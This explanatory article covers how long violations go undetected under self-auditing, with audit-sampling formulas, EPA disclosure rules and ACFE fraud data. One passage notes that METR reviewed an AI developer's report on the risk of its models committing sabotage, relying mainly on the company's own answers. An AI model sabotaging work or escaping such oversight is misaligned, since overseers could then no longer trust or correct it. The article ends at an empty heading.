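# How long rule violations go undetected when organizations audit themselves

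## What self-auditing is and how its delays are measured

In a self-audit regime, the organization bound by a rule also gathers the main evidence of whether it complies. For example, a factory measures its own emissions, a bank reviews its own accounts, an intelligence agency checks its own database searches, and an AI developer examines its own training runs. A regulator, court or hired assessor may make the final judgment, but they mostly read what the organization has written.

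Governments accept self-auditing because, as Root Martinez (2019) points out in *The Compliance Process*, they have a very limited ability to detect misconduct inside private organizations and must depend on those organizations to police their own members. Punishing every violation as hard as possible would give companies a reason not to look for violations, so regulators offer leniency to companies that look and report what they find.

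The drawback of self-auditing is that a violation can continue for months or years before anyone who could stop it knows about it. This delay is hard to measure because people start and stop the count at different events.

### Who checks what

The first checks come from the operating staff, who do the work and run the everyday controls on it. A compliance office advises and monitors them and challenges what they do. This office is still part of management. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, warned in a position paper on its "Three Lines Model" that such offices are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines.

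Internal audit is a unit inside an organization that checks the organization's controls and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. In the Institute of Internal Auditors' model, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and meets the chief auditor without managers present. Internal auditors should also refuse to vouch for any activity they run or recently ran. The board answers to outsiders for the whole organization, but it learns about the organization mainly from managers' and auditors' reports.

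The IIA replaced that paper in July 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the new version keeps the core structure. The risk specialist Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the description of compliance-type roles is now so broad that it covers an information security team that also runs its own controls. This overlap matters because a team that monitors a control it operates is partly assessing its own work.

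Regulators and independent assessors are outside the organization, but internal auditors can give assurance to them too, as IIA UK's *The three lines of defence* notes, so an outside check may rest on an inside one. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes such an arrangement at the AI developer Anthropic. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence. There are decent security reasons for this, but it leaves a reviewer much better able to catch a weak argument than a fact that nobody inside has noticed.

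### Self-certification, internal audit and self-reporting

Self-certification is an organization's formal statement, based on its own tests, that it meets a rule. The International Electrotechnical Commission's dictionary entry *first-party attestation* deprecates the term "self-certification" because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies. Certification in the strict sense comes from a third party, as IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) explains. "Self-certification" is still in everyday use, and it is useful as long as readers remember that the organization is vouching for itself.

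Self-certification is an organization's statement that it complies with a rule, and self-reporting is its disclosure to an authority that it has, or may have, broken one. Internal audit is an inquiry that could support either statement. Its findings go to the board, which may not pass them on, so a regulator can be unaware of violations that an excellent internal audit unit has found. A company can also honestly certify compliance every year for a process that stopped complying long ago.

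The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a well-documented self-reporting scheme that can lower penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *EPA's Audit Policy Program* (EPA, 2021) distinguishes discovering a violation from disclosing it. The discovery must be voluntary, which generally excludes violations found through monitoring that a law or permit already required. This test does not depend on whether the law required the company to report the violation afterwards.

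### From onset to correction

Onset is the date a violation begins. Recognition occurs when someone in the organization realizes it is a violation. Escalation occurs when a person with the authority and the will to stop it learns of it, disclosure when people outside the organization learn of it, and correction when the violation ends. Disclosure and correction can happen in either order, since some companies fix the problem before reporting it, while others report it first and take months to fix it.

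Three lags lie on this timeline:

- The detection lag is the time from onset until someone in the organization recognizes the violation as one.
- The escalation lag is the time from that recognition until the violation reaches someone with the authority and the will to stop it.
- The disclosure lag is the time from recognition until the regulator, court, affected party or public is aware of it. (Each of these audiences can have its own.)

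Adding the detection, escalation and disclosure lags together counts some time twice, because the escalation and disclosure lags start on the same day. The time outsiders went without knowing about a violation is the detection lag plus the disclosure lag.

In a hypothetical example, a rule requires a factory to run an exhaust filter whenever its furnace is burning, and the furnace burns day and night.

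| Date | Event | Point on the timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | A software update starts switching the filter off at night | Onset |
| 10 June 2022 | A technician notices the filter's lower power use and logs it as a saving | None |
| 1 February 2024 | An engineer rereads the rule and realizes that the factory is breaking it | Recognition |
| 15 March 2024 | The plant director hears of the problem and orders a repair | Escalation |
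| 20 March 2024 | The filter runs through the night again | Correction |
| 1 April 2024 | The company writes to the regulator | Disclosure |

The detection lag is 35 months, the escalation lag is six weeks, and the disclosure lag is two months. The company can truthfully say in a press release that it reported the matter two months after discovering it. A neighbor who breathed the exhaust can also truthfully say that the news came three years late, while the director, who counts from the day he heard, puts the delay at 17 days.

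EPA's scheme sets the starting date by rule. A company has 21 days to disclose, counted from the day on which "any officer, director, employee or agent" has objectively good grounds to think that the company may have broken a rule. The engineer's knowledge is enough to start the count, so the director's 17 days are irrelevant. The deadline was 22 February, and the letter went out 39 days late. The repair was on time, because an older EPA summary gives companies 60 days from discovery to correct a violation in most cases, and the factory took 48.

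The outcome could be worse for the company. EPA judges discovery by what a prudent person with the same information would have believed, regardless of what the employee actually thought. If a prudent technician would have suspected something on seeing the power readings, discovery moves back to June 2022 and the two months become almost 22. Recognition, as defined above, depends instead on what someone actually thought, so comparing delays across organizations can be badly misleading without checking which of the two measures each organization used.

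Companies cannot extend the deadline by waiting until they are certain, either. EPA accepts a disclosure that a company "may have" broken the law, and each violation found during a long audit has its own 21-day disclosure deadline, even if the audit has months left to run. If the invented company owned a second plant with the same filter, software and working practices, EPA would expect it to infer a possible violation there and disclose both together.

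### Why the rule has to be exact

These dates exist only if the rule can be broken on a particular day. Standard definitions in auditing are written for rules of this kind. IEC defines attestation as a statement that an organization has demonstrated fulfilment of "specified requirements", and the IIA describes assurance as a comparison with "established criteria". Many real rules are looser. Root Martinez contrasts bright-line rules with less precise standards, using an example from the antiquities trade. The rule that an importer's customs declaration must be truthful is simple enough in principle, but the trade's understanding that objects from Iraq may be loot is much harder to turn into a procedure.

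Suppose the factory only had a duty to take reasonable care to limit its emissions. Running without the filter might be reasonable for one night but surely not for three years. The violation would have begun at some point in between, but no measurement could establish the day. The company and its regulator could agree on every fact and still date the start of the violation a year apart. Root Martinez also uses "compliance" to cover an organization's own internal policies, whose writers may not have considered that an auditor might try to date a breach.

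Sometimes a court or regulator clarifies a rule's exact meaning only after a practice has begun. Lawyers may then date the violation from the start of the practice, while staff date it from the ruling.

A rule also needs a unit for counting violations. The factory's conduct could count as one violation lasting three years, or as more than 1,100 violations lasting a night each. Counting by night halves the average detection lag to about a year and a half for the nights before the engineer's discovery, even though the factory's conduct is the same.

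### Error, accepted practice and concealment

How long a violation lasts and which checks could end it depend largely on what the people around it know.

Sometimes nobody has noticed the violation, as when the filter goes off at night and no one is looking. Interviews, managers' certificates and the hotline can't reveal it, even if everyone is honest, because no one knows about it. Auditors can find it by comparing actual operation with the rule, for example by measuring the exhaust at three in the morning.

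In other cases the staff know about the practice but do not regard it as a violation. They may think it is lawful or too small to matter, or they may have classified it as something else. Root Martinez traces one large detection failure to employees classifying a safety fault as a matter of customer convenience and so giving it low priority. More measurement adds little in such cases because staff already have the readings, as the technician did in 2022. Somebody has to compare the practice with the text of the rule, and often the people who know the practice work in a different department from those who know the rule. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for boards, makes the broader point that risks become harder to detect when departments don't share information. A newcomer who asks a naive question may be more likely to notice the violation than an experienced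 auditor who shares the staff's assumptions.

When a violation is deliberately concealed, somebody recognized it on the day it began, so on the definitions above the detection lag is zero and the whole delay falls into escalation and disclosure. This puts the blame in the right place, because people in the organization knew about the violation and did not pass that knowledge on. The people hiding it may write the records that auditors read, and an audit date fixed months ahead gives them time to prepare. Checks can work when they use evidence that the concealers do not control, such as the results of an unannounced test, an outside measurement or the account of a colleague willing to talk. If the concealers run the organization, they could stop the violation but are unwilling to, and the escalation lag continues for as long as they stay in charge.

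Cases shift from one of these conditions to another. When a supervisor learns of an honest error and doesn't report it, the case becomes one of concealment, and everyone involved then has a motive to remember the error and forget that it went unreported. The date the supervisor learned of the error may be the hardest one for an investigator to establish.

### How violations come to light

Organizations plan to find violations through scheduled audits, in which auditors pick an area, examine records or test controls, and report what they find. Each audit has only some chance of finding a violation, and some violations fall in blind spots that repeated audits will also miss. Auditors can also conduct unscheduled reviews after an incident or a sudden change. Gomez and colleagues recommend these reviews for AI developers that need answers before the next audit is due.

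Automated monitoring replaces the visit with software that tests transactions or logs as they arrive. It can cut the detection lag to almost nothing, but only for the conditions it was programmed to detect. In the invented factory, an alarm for a broken filter would not have gone off, because the filter worked but was switched off.

Tips come from employees, customers, suppliers or the people harmed. They are one of the few detection methods that work well against concealment, but only if they reach someone with no interest in suppressing them. A complaints office that reports to the person complained about does not meet this condition.

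The category of accidental discovery is broader than ideal. It includes cases where an engineer migrating a database, or a lawyer answering an unrelated question, notices something odd and follows it up. It also includes the factory's engineer, unless somebody had asked her to check the rule.

Finally, violations can be found by outsiders such as inspectors, journalists, academic researchers and opponents in a lawsuit. EPA's leniency generally depends on the company finding the violation before the agency or a third party likely would have. When an outsider finds it first and tells the regulator, the regulator may know before the organization does. The disclosure lag is then zero or negative, which looks excellent even though the organization missed the violation entirely.

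## How sampling and audit frequency set the delay

Auditors usually read only a sample of records, and that sample may contain only clean records even when the organization is breaking the rule. If nobody else is likely to notice the violation first, the detection lag depends mainly on how likely each audit is to catch it and how often audits happen.

### One audit

If 1% of an organization's records contain violations, a record picked at random has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that two random picks are both clean is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance that 100 are all clean is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. An auditor who checks 100 random records therefore has about a 63% chance of finding at least one violation.

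If a share r of the records are violations and the auditor reads n of them, then:

Chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − r)^n

The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) uses this formula for its scheduled sampling. The middle column of the table applies the formula to 100 records, and the last column comes from FSIS's *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020).

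| Share of records in violation | Chance that 100 records include a violation | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | 59 |
| 1% | 63% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |

The number in the last column is always close to 3 divided by the share of violations, which gives a quick way to check an audit plan. A sample large enough to reveal one kind of violation can be too small to reliably reveal a rarer one. For example, 800 samples will almost certainly reveal a violation that affects 1% of records, but they have only a 55% chance of revealing one that affects 0.1%. An AI developer looking for a fault that occurs in one training episode out of a thousand would need to check about 3,000 episodes.

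The size of the organization hardly matters, unless the sample is a large part of the archive. Auditors call a search for at least one example of something rare "discovery sampling". The US Government Accountability Office's guide *Statistical Sampling* gives an example with 500 records, five of which contain errors. To have a 95% chance of finding an error, an auditor must check 225 records rather than 300, because each clean record slightly raises the chance that the next one contains an error. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2007) derived a formula for such cases that election officials can work out on a simple calculator, and it also gives 225.

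A sample with no violations can still come from a set of records that contains many. McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reprints figures from an accountants' guide, puts the upper limit on the true violation rate at 0.6% when auditors have read 500 records and found no violations. An organization that creates a million records a year could therefore have 6,000 violations a year and still have about a 5% chance of getting this result.

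### What the sampling formula assumes

The formula requires a random sample, complete records and an auditor who reads every record correctly. These conditions fail in different ways.

A random sample must give every record a chance of being selected. The invented factory in the previous section switched its exhaust filter off every night. If nights make up half of all hours, ten exhaust readings at random hours have a 99.9% chance of including one with the filter off. If the auditors take readings only during office hours, even ten thousand would all miss the violation. In the formula, r is the share of violations among the records the auditors could have drawn, so it is zero when they can draw only daytime readings.

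Incomplete records have a similar effect. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of US public companies, warns that auditors can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To look for sales missing from the accounts, they could check whether each shipment in the shipping documents was recorded as a sale. In general, auditors need another list that would include the missing items, and for some violations nobody keeps one.

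If an auditor recognizes only half of the violations she reads, a true violation rate of 1% works like a rate of 0.5%. Her chance of finding at least one violation falls from 63% to 39% in 100 records, and from 95% to 78% in 300. She can make up for this by reading twice as many records. But if she has misunderstood the rule and recognizes none of the violations, a larger sample won't help. The PCAOB calls this kind of failure "nonsampling risk" and notes that it can remain even when the auditor examines every item.

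The first audit after a violation begins can be much less likely to detect it than later audits, because the sample may include records from before the violation began. Suppose a violation affecting 1% of records began a month before a yearly audit, and the auditor draws 100 records from the whole year. Only a twelfth of the records come from the affected month, so about 0.08% of the year's records are in violation. The chance of finding one is then 8%, compared with 63% if the violation had lasted all year.

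### Repeated audits

Suppose that audits take place every T months and that each has a probability p of finding a violation that is present (the detection probability). If a violation is equally likely to begin at any moment between two audits, it will continue for T/2 months on average before the first audit, which is the whole detection lag if every audit is perfect (p = 1). GlobalSpec's *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, an extract from an engineering textbook, gives the same result for equipment whose failures can go unnoticed until the next check.

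When audits are imperfect, each miss adds another T months. Let m be the average number of audits needed to find the violation. The first audit always takes place. With probability 1 − p it misses, and the auditors are back where they started, with m more audits to go on average. So m = 1 + (1 − p)m, which gives m = 1/p. The first of these audits comes after T/2 months on average, and the other 1/p − 1 follow at intervals of T months:

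Mean detection lag = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

*Shewhart control chart* (Ho, 2023) gives the same formula for factories that measure a few items at regular intervals to check whether a production process has drifted.

Yearly audits that find every violation have a mean lag of 12 × (1 − 0.5) = 6 months. Quarterly audits that each find a violation 20% of the time have a mean lag of 3 × (5 − 0.5) = 13.5 months, more than twice as long even though they are more frequent. The quarterly audits would need a detection probability of 40% to match the yearly ones.

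Some violations also last much longer than the mean. With p = 0.2, about 17% survive eight quarterly audits, and about 9% survive 11, or more than two and a half years. A board that hears "we find problems in about a year on average" may not realize that many violations last three times as long.

#### More records or more audits

The sampling formula and the lag formula are connected because sample size affects p. Suppose an organization can read 1,200 records a year. It could read 100 every month or all 1,200 in one yearly audit.

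If 10% of records are violations, either sample will almost certainly contain one, so monthly audits find the problem in about two weeks on average and the yearly audit in six months. If only 0.1% are violations, the mean lag is about 10 months with monthly audits and 11 with the yearly one. The schedule makes little difference for such rare violations, and the lag depends mainly on how many records people read per year. Frequent audits help most with common violations, where even a small sample is enough. Ho gives students a version of this problem. Four plans all measure eight items an hour, at intervals from 15 minutes to two hours, and students are asked which plan suits shifts of different sizes.

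Checking more often takes more of the auditors' time and produces more false alarms. In Ho's example, a factory that measures four items every hour gets a false alarm about every 370 hours, and measuring every half hour doubles the number of false alarms. An organization that investigates every alarm properly also has to pay to investigate the false ones.

#### How often is worth it

The best interval between audits balances the cost of auditing against the harm done by undetected violations. Suppose an audit costs $10,000, a new violation begins once every six years on average, and each month a violation goes undetected costs $10,000. With perfect audits, the cheapest interval is a year. The organization then spends $10,000 a year on audits and loses another $10,000 a year to violations (six months of losses every six years). If each audit finds a violation only 20% of the time, the cheapest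 interval drops to four months and the total cost triples to $60,000 a year.

The best interval between audits is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost of an undetected month. If that cost were four times as high, the organization with perfect audits should audit twice as often, or every six months. *When Should the FDA Inspect Pharmaceutical Manufacturing Facilities* (2023) reports a similar pattern from simulated inspections of drug factories. Under the optimal rules, inspections came earlier and caught more failures as the penalty for a failure rose. When the penalty was low, a fixed rule that didn't depend on the penalty caught more failures than the optimal rules but had a worse overall value.

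Contrary to this reasoning, an organization with weak audits can be wrong to hold more of them, as Berrade, Scarf and Cavalcante show in *Some insights into the effect of maintenance quality for a protection system*. They study a backup component whose failure stays hidden until somebody inspects it. Each inspection may miss a real failure or report a false one, and false reports lead engineers to replace sound parts, sometimes with worse ones. When inspections are unreliable enough, the cheapest policy in their model is to stop inspecting.

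They also give two examples in which inspections miss 80% or 90% of failures and the cheapest policy is to replace the component at every scheduled date, whatever its condition. The factory could similarly reinstall the approved filter settings every quarter. This would limit a software error to three months even if nobody noticed it, but it would also erase some of the evidence of a violation.

### Blind spots

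The lag formula assumes that audits are independent, so that a violation that escapes one audit has the same chance p of being caught at the next. But in a 2019 text published by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, the consultancy Protiviti observed that auditors generally don't change their testing methods from one audit to the next. If a test misses a violation because it examines the wrong thing, the same test will miss it again at the next audit.

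Suppose that a share b of violations fall in a blind spot, where the test can't find them at all, and that each audit finds any other violation with probability p. For violations that were all present before the first of k audits:

Share still undetected after k audits = b + (1 − b)(1 − p)^k

The first term is the blind spot, which stays constant, and the second is the visible remainder, which shrinks with every audit. If b is 0.3 and p is 0.2, two years of quarterly audits leave 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8^8, or about 42%, of the violations undetected. The test will never find 72% of those.

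Monthly audits over the same two years would reduce the undetected share to just over 30%, and no audit frequency could reduce it further. If the organization instead kept its quarterly schedule and improved the test so that only 10% of violations were in a blind spot, about 25% would go undetected, with a third as many audits as the monthly schedule.

Auditing never ends the violations in the blind spot, so their average lag is infinite and the mean lag is not useful here. An organization that averages only the violations it has found may report a short, steady detection lag while a growing number of violations continue undetected. The alert list in the US National Security Agency's phone-records program was one such blind spot.

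One audit can't show what share of violations a test can never find. Suppose that investigators later learn of 100 violations that were present during an audit, and that the audit found 20 of them. Each violation may have had a 20% chance of detection, or the test may always find 20% of violations and never the other 80%. A second audit using the same test would find about 16 more violations in the first case and none in the second. After eight audits, about 17 violations would remain undetected in the first case and 80 in the second.

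A falling number of findings may therefore mean either that the organization has cleaned up its conduct or that the auditors have already found everything their test can detect. One way to tell these apart is to run a different test on the same records, preferably one designed by different people.

### Announced and surprise audits

The calculations so far treat p as fixed, but people who want to hide a violation can lower it. *Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) describes a field study in which inspectors monitored fish markets for illegal sales of hake. Inspectors visited some markets on a predictable schedule and others unpredictably, and they varied how often they came. The researchers used mystery shoppers to measure the results. Hiding the fish was about 3.5 times as common where visits were both frequent and predictable as under any other combination. Vendors in those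 markets had the best chance to learn the schedule.

Suppose an organization moves from quarterly to monthly audits, and hiding lowers the detection probability from 20% to 5%. Under the lag formula, the mean lag would rise from 13.5 months to 19.5. The fall to 5% is invented, because the fish study did not measure detection lags. Monthly audits would still give a shorter mean lag than the quarterly ones as long as the detection probability stayed above about 7%. When an organization audits itself, the staff under audit may know the dates, the scope and even the auditors, so hiding is probably easier for them than it was for the fish vendors.

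Surprise audits lengthen the average lag because the gaps between them are uneven. If audits arrive at random with the same average gap T, a violation is more likely to begin during a long gap than a short one, since long gaps cover more time. When the chance of an audit is the same every day, the average wait for the next one is T rather than T/2, and the mean lag becomes T/p. For yearly audits that never miss, the lag doubles from 6 months to 12, but for the quarterly audits with p = 0.2, it rises only from 13.5 months to 15.

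Regular audits find honest mistakes sooner than surprise audits do, but surprise audits are worth the longer average wait when people would otherwise prepare for the visit. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion using a mathematical model of a regulator inspecting a firm that cares about its reputation. In the model, periodic reviews are best when the regulator mainly wants information, while random inspections are best when it mainly wants to keep the firm working on quality, because a firm that knows the inspection date will make an effort shortly before it and slack off afterwards.

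When both aims matter, the best policy in the model combines scheduled and random inspections. After each inspection, the firm has a fixed period with no inspections. The regulator then inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random, with a chance of inspection that no longer depends on how long they have waited. This policy is simple enough for an internal audit unit to copy, but the model assumes that an inspection fully reveals the firm's quality, which few audits do.

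The model also assumes that the regulator carries out the inspections it promises. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) drops this assumption. It opens with Boeing, which had self-certified nearly all of its work by 2018, and the two 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In the paper's model, a company reports whether it is complying, and the inspector can check the report only by paying for an inspection.

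If the company always reports honestly, the inspector knows the result beforehand and is tempted to skip the inspection to save money. With a fixed schedule, the company notices a missed inspection and stops making an effort, which gives the inspector a reason to turn up. With secret random dates, the company can't tell whether an inspection was skipped or never due. Predictable inspections are therefore best unless the inspector can make a binding commitment to inspect, in which case random ones would be cheaper.

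An internal audit unit with a tight budget has much the same temptation to skip random audits, and nobody will complain if it does. Achim and Knoepfle suggest that one body could plan the inspections and another carry them out, or that inspectors could keep public records that outsiders can verify. Either would make it harder to skip a random audit unnoticed.

### When someone else finds it first

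A violation can come to light through an audit, a tip from an employee, or discovery by an outsider. The simplest way to combine these routes is to give each a monthly rate. A rate of 0.04 means that a violation still undetected at the start of a month has about a 4% chance of being detected by that route during the month. If the routes work independently and their rates stay constant, the mean lag in months is 1 divided by the sum of the rates.

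The quarterly audits with p = 0.2 have a mean lag of 13.5 months, or a detection rate of about 0.074 a month. Suppose tips add 0.04 a month and outsiders add 0.01. The total rate is then 0.124 a month, which gives a mean lag of about 8 months. Audits account for about 60% of the discoveries, tips for 32% and outsiders for 8%. Treating scheduled audits as a constant monthly rate is an approximation, but an exact calculation with audits every three months gives 8.1 months.

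The other routes matter most for violations that audits can't detect. In the blind-spot example, 42% of violations were still undetected after two years of quarterly audits. If tips and outsiders also had those two years to find them, about 30% of this group would remain undetected. That is roughly 13% of the original violations, a lower share than more frequent audits could have achieved.

The sum is accurate only if the routes are independent, and they often fail together. When employees and auditors share the same mistaken reading of a rule, neither group recognizes the violation, so both of their detection rates fall to zero. That leaves only outsiders, who detect violations at a rate of 0.01 per month, and the mean lag rises from 8 months to 100.

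## What records of past violations show, and what they miss

The mean-lag formula only helps an organization that knows how likely its audits are to find a violation, and few know this. Another approach is to measure how long detected violations lasted. Fraud examiners have collected thousands of such cases, but their records leave out undetected violations.

### How long detected frauds lasted

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has published studies of its members' cases since 1996. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of occupational fraud, in which people steal from or cheat the organization they work for. The cases come from 143 countries and territories, though about 43% are from the United States and Canada.

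From July to September 2025, ACFE ran an online survey asking each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. ACFE received 10,276 responses, of which 2,402 were usable.

The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Examiners caught a third within six months, but 5% lasted more than five years. The table compares ACFE's figures with a simple model with the same median, in which an undetected fraud has the same chance of detection every month.

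| Time since the fraud began | Still undetected in ACFE's cases | Still undetected in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 67% | 71% |
| 1 year | 44% | 50% |
| 2 years | 22% | 25% |
| 3 years | 13% | 13% |
| 4 years | 9% | 6% |
| 5 years | 5% | 3% |

The model fits surprisingly well, which gives some support for treating detection as a constant monthly rate. It underestimates the number of very long frauds, probably because some frauds are much harder to find than others. Long frauds also cost far more, with a median loss of $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years, compared with $40,000 for those caught within six months.

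Since fraudsters know about their own frauds from the first day, these durations measure mostly escalation lag.

### How the frauds came to light

| First sign of the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
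| Accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or other monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. The remaining 5% of cases came to light in other ways.

The durations in the last column are a poor guide to how fast each method works, because each fraud is counted only under the method that found it first. This weakens ACFE's conclusion that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones. If tips and internal audits each had a constant monthly chance of finding a fraud, the frauds found by tips would have the same median duration as those found by internal audits, even if one method were much better than the other. The better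 method would find a larger number of frauds, but the median wouldn't reflect that.

If all the methods together take 12 months to find half of the frauds, and internal audit accounts for 15% of discoveries, then internal audit alone would take roughly 12 / 0.15 = 80 months to find half. Tips alone would take about 28 months. These estimates assume constant, independent detection rates and ignore frauds that nobody ever found, so they are probably too short. Internal audit also could not find fraud at the 20% of organizations that had no internal audit department, but adjusting for this would not change the comparison much.

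The 24-month median for police notifications may reflect the kind of fraud involved more than how well the police detect it, because outsiders are left to discover the frauds that everyone inside the organization has missed for two years. ACFE's breakdown of losses by detection method also includes only 32 police notifications and 16 confessions, so the medians for both could easily change in the next edition.

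### Executives, hotlines and other correlations

In ACFE's data, frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months, those by managers 14 months and those by owners or executives 23 months. Executives can override controls and intimidate people who ask questions, so one would expect their frauds to last longer. But they also commit different types of fraud. False financial statements featured in 20% of the cases from executive and upper-management departments, compared with 6% of all cases, and such frauds tend to last a long time whoever commits them. The figures don't separate the effect of rank from the effect of fraud type.

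Violations lasted a median of 11 months at organizations with a formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one. A separate table in the same study, which compares organizations with and without a hotline, gives medians of 12 and 17 months. Size could explain part of this gap. Among the larger organizations, 85% had a hotline, compared with 24% of those with fewer than 100 employees. The small organizations were also much less likely to have the other controls in the study, such as surprise audits (16% against 52%).

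| Control | Median duration with it | Median duration without it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise audits | 8 months | 16 months |
| Proactive data monitoring | 9 months | 16 months |
| Management review | 10 months | 18 months |
| Internal audit department | 12 months | 18 months |
| Code of conduct | 12 months | 18 months |
| External audit of financial statements | 12 months | 15 months |

The controls in this table may not be what caused the quicker detection. Organizations with a code of conduct found frauds six months sooner, the same gap as for an internal audit department, although a code involves no inspection. Perhaps the code encourages employees to speak up, but a simpler explanation is that well-run organizations tend to have both a code and better ways of finding fraud. ACFE writes only that controls are "associated with" quicker detection, and the 50% reduction for surprise audits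 should be read the same way.

### Why fraud is a poor guide to honest mistakes

Only 11% of the frauds in ACFE's cases involved no concealment, and in 39% the perpetrators created false paper documents. An honest mistake usually leaves the records intact, so an auditor who reads the right ones should find it more easily than a concealed fraud.

On the other hand, colleagues have less to notice. In 84% of the fraud cases, the fraudster showed at least one behavioral warning sign, most often living beyond their means. An exhaust filter that switches itself off at night doesn't give employees extra money to spend, so that sign would be missing. The 43% figure for tips is also a poor guide to a practice that everyone at the organization considers lawful.

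The organization was the victim in all of these cases, which usually gives its managers a reason to want the fraud found. Breaking an emissions rule, by contrast, may save the organization money. The ACFE category closest to this kind of violation is probably financial statement fraud, since false accounts can make the whole organization look healthier. It had the longest median duration of any fraud type in the study, at 24 months, followed by expense fraud at 18 months. Theft of cash on hand had the shortest, at 9 months.

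### Why recorded durations mislead

Suppose that six violations of the same rule begin at an invented company in 2024.

| Case | Began | Found | Duration | Found by the end of 2025? | Running on 1 January 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 January 2024 | 1 April 2024 | 3 months | Yes | No |
| B | 1 June 2024 | 1 October 2024 | 4 months | Yes | No |
| C | 1 November 2024 | 1 May 2025 | 6 months | Yes | Yes |
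| D | 1 February 2024 | 1 August 2025 | 18 months | Yes | Yes |
| E | 1 July 2024 | 1 July 2028 | 48 months | No | Yes |
| F | 1 April 2024 | Never (ended on 1 April 2030 with a change of software) | 72 months | No | Yes |

The six violations last 25 months on average. A researcher who collects every case found by the end of 2025 will get cases A to D, which average less than 8 months. If she waits until 2028, she can add case E, which doubles the average to about 16 months, but she will never get case F.

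Another researcher might list every violation under way on 1 January 2025 and follow each one to its end. The two shortest cases had already ended by that date, so the list would contain only cases C to F, which average 36 months.

#### Cases that are still running

Missing cases like E affects ACFE's study less than the example suggests. The study includes frauds that began long before 2024, and if frauds begin at a steady rate, the old ones that surface now offset the recent ones that are still hidden.

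This no longer works when violations are becoming more common. A violation found today after five years began when fewer violations were starting, so long-lasting violations are underrepresented among those found. Suppose violations last 12 months on average, with a constant monthly chance of detection, and the number of new ones doubles every year. The violations found at any given time would then have lasted only about 7 months on average. The effect is strongest for new activities. A company that has used a system for three years can't have found a violation in it that lasted five, and it may have a record of quick discoveries only because the slow ones haven't happened yet.

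#### Snapshots

A list of violations running on a particular day has the opposite bias. A violation that lasts four years is 48 times as likely to be on the list as one that lasts a month. If violations begin at a steady rate, the average total duration of those on the list is:

Mean duration in a snapshot = (mean of the squared durations) / (mean duration)

If violations last 12 months on average and the chance of detection is the same every month, an inspector who arrives on a random day and traces each current violation from start to finish would report an average of 24 months. This is twice the true average because longer violations are more likely to be under way on the day of the inspection.

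A look-back scan, which searches stored records for past violations, can avoid this bias because it also finds violations that have ended. However, it is limited to the period the records cover and the kinds of violation the search can recognize.

#### Why better detection can look worse

Suppose the invented company introduces a new test on 1 January 2026 and immediately finds cases E and F, which have lasted 18 and 21 months. The test cuts the average duration of all six violations from 25 months to 12. But the average duration of the violations found so far rises from less than 8 months to almost 12, so the board may doubt that the test was worth the money.

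The median duration of frauds in ACFE's studies fell from 18 months in 2016 to 12 in 2022 and has stayed there since. Organizations may be finding fraud faster, or fewer long-running frauds may be coming to light, but the durations alone don't show which.

ACFE asked each examiner for their largest case, which adds another bias. Long frauds tend to cost more, so that case is likely to be one of the examiner's longer ones. This matters most for the 29% of respondents who had investigated more than 20 cases in two years and could describe only one. The 12-month median is therefore probably too high for detected frauds in general. It may still be too low for all frauds, including undetected ones, although some of those were presumably small thefts that ended before anyone could notice.

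### Using later corrections to date a missed problem

Later events sometimes show that an earlier check missed something. Calvin (2017), in *Material Weakness Discovery Lag and Misstatement Risk*, used corrections to company accounts as signs of missed weaknesses. Auditors of US public companies report a "material weakness" when a company's financial controls are so poor that a serious error in the accounts could go undetected. If a company later has to correct its accounts for a given year, it probably had a material weakness that year, even if the auditors didn't report one.

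Calvin checked whether auditors had reported a weakness in the same area of the accounts as the error. They reported one in the year of the error in only about 4% of cases, and within the next three years in about another 30%. In the remaining 66%, they had not reported one after three years.

Calvin describes the last group as delays of more than three years. But the group must also include weaknesses that auditors never found, and it may include errors that had some other cause, so 66% is better read as an upper limit on the share of very long delays.

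An auditor who finds one weakness must decide whether to look for more, and the standards leave this to professional judgment. With little time and few staff, the auditor may reasonably put off the extra tests until the following year, so Calvin doesn't conclude that the auditors broke their own rules. His broader sample of 8,648 company-years from 2004 to 2013 is consistent with such delays. Companies with a reported weakness in one year were more likely to have a new one reported the next year, and the new weaknesses were associated with errors in the earlier year's accounts.

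### The Arthur Andersen estimate

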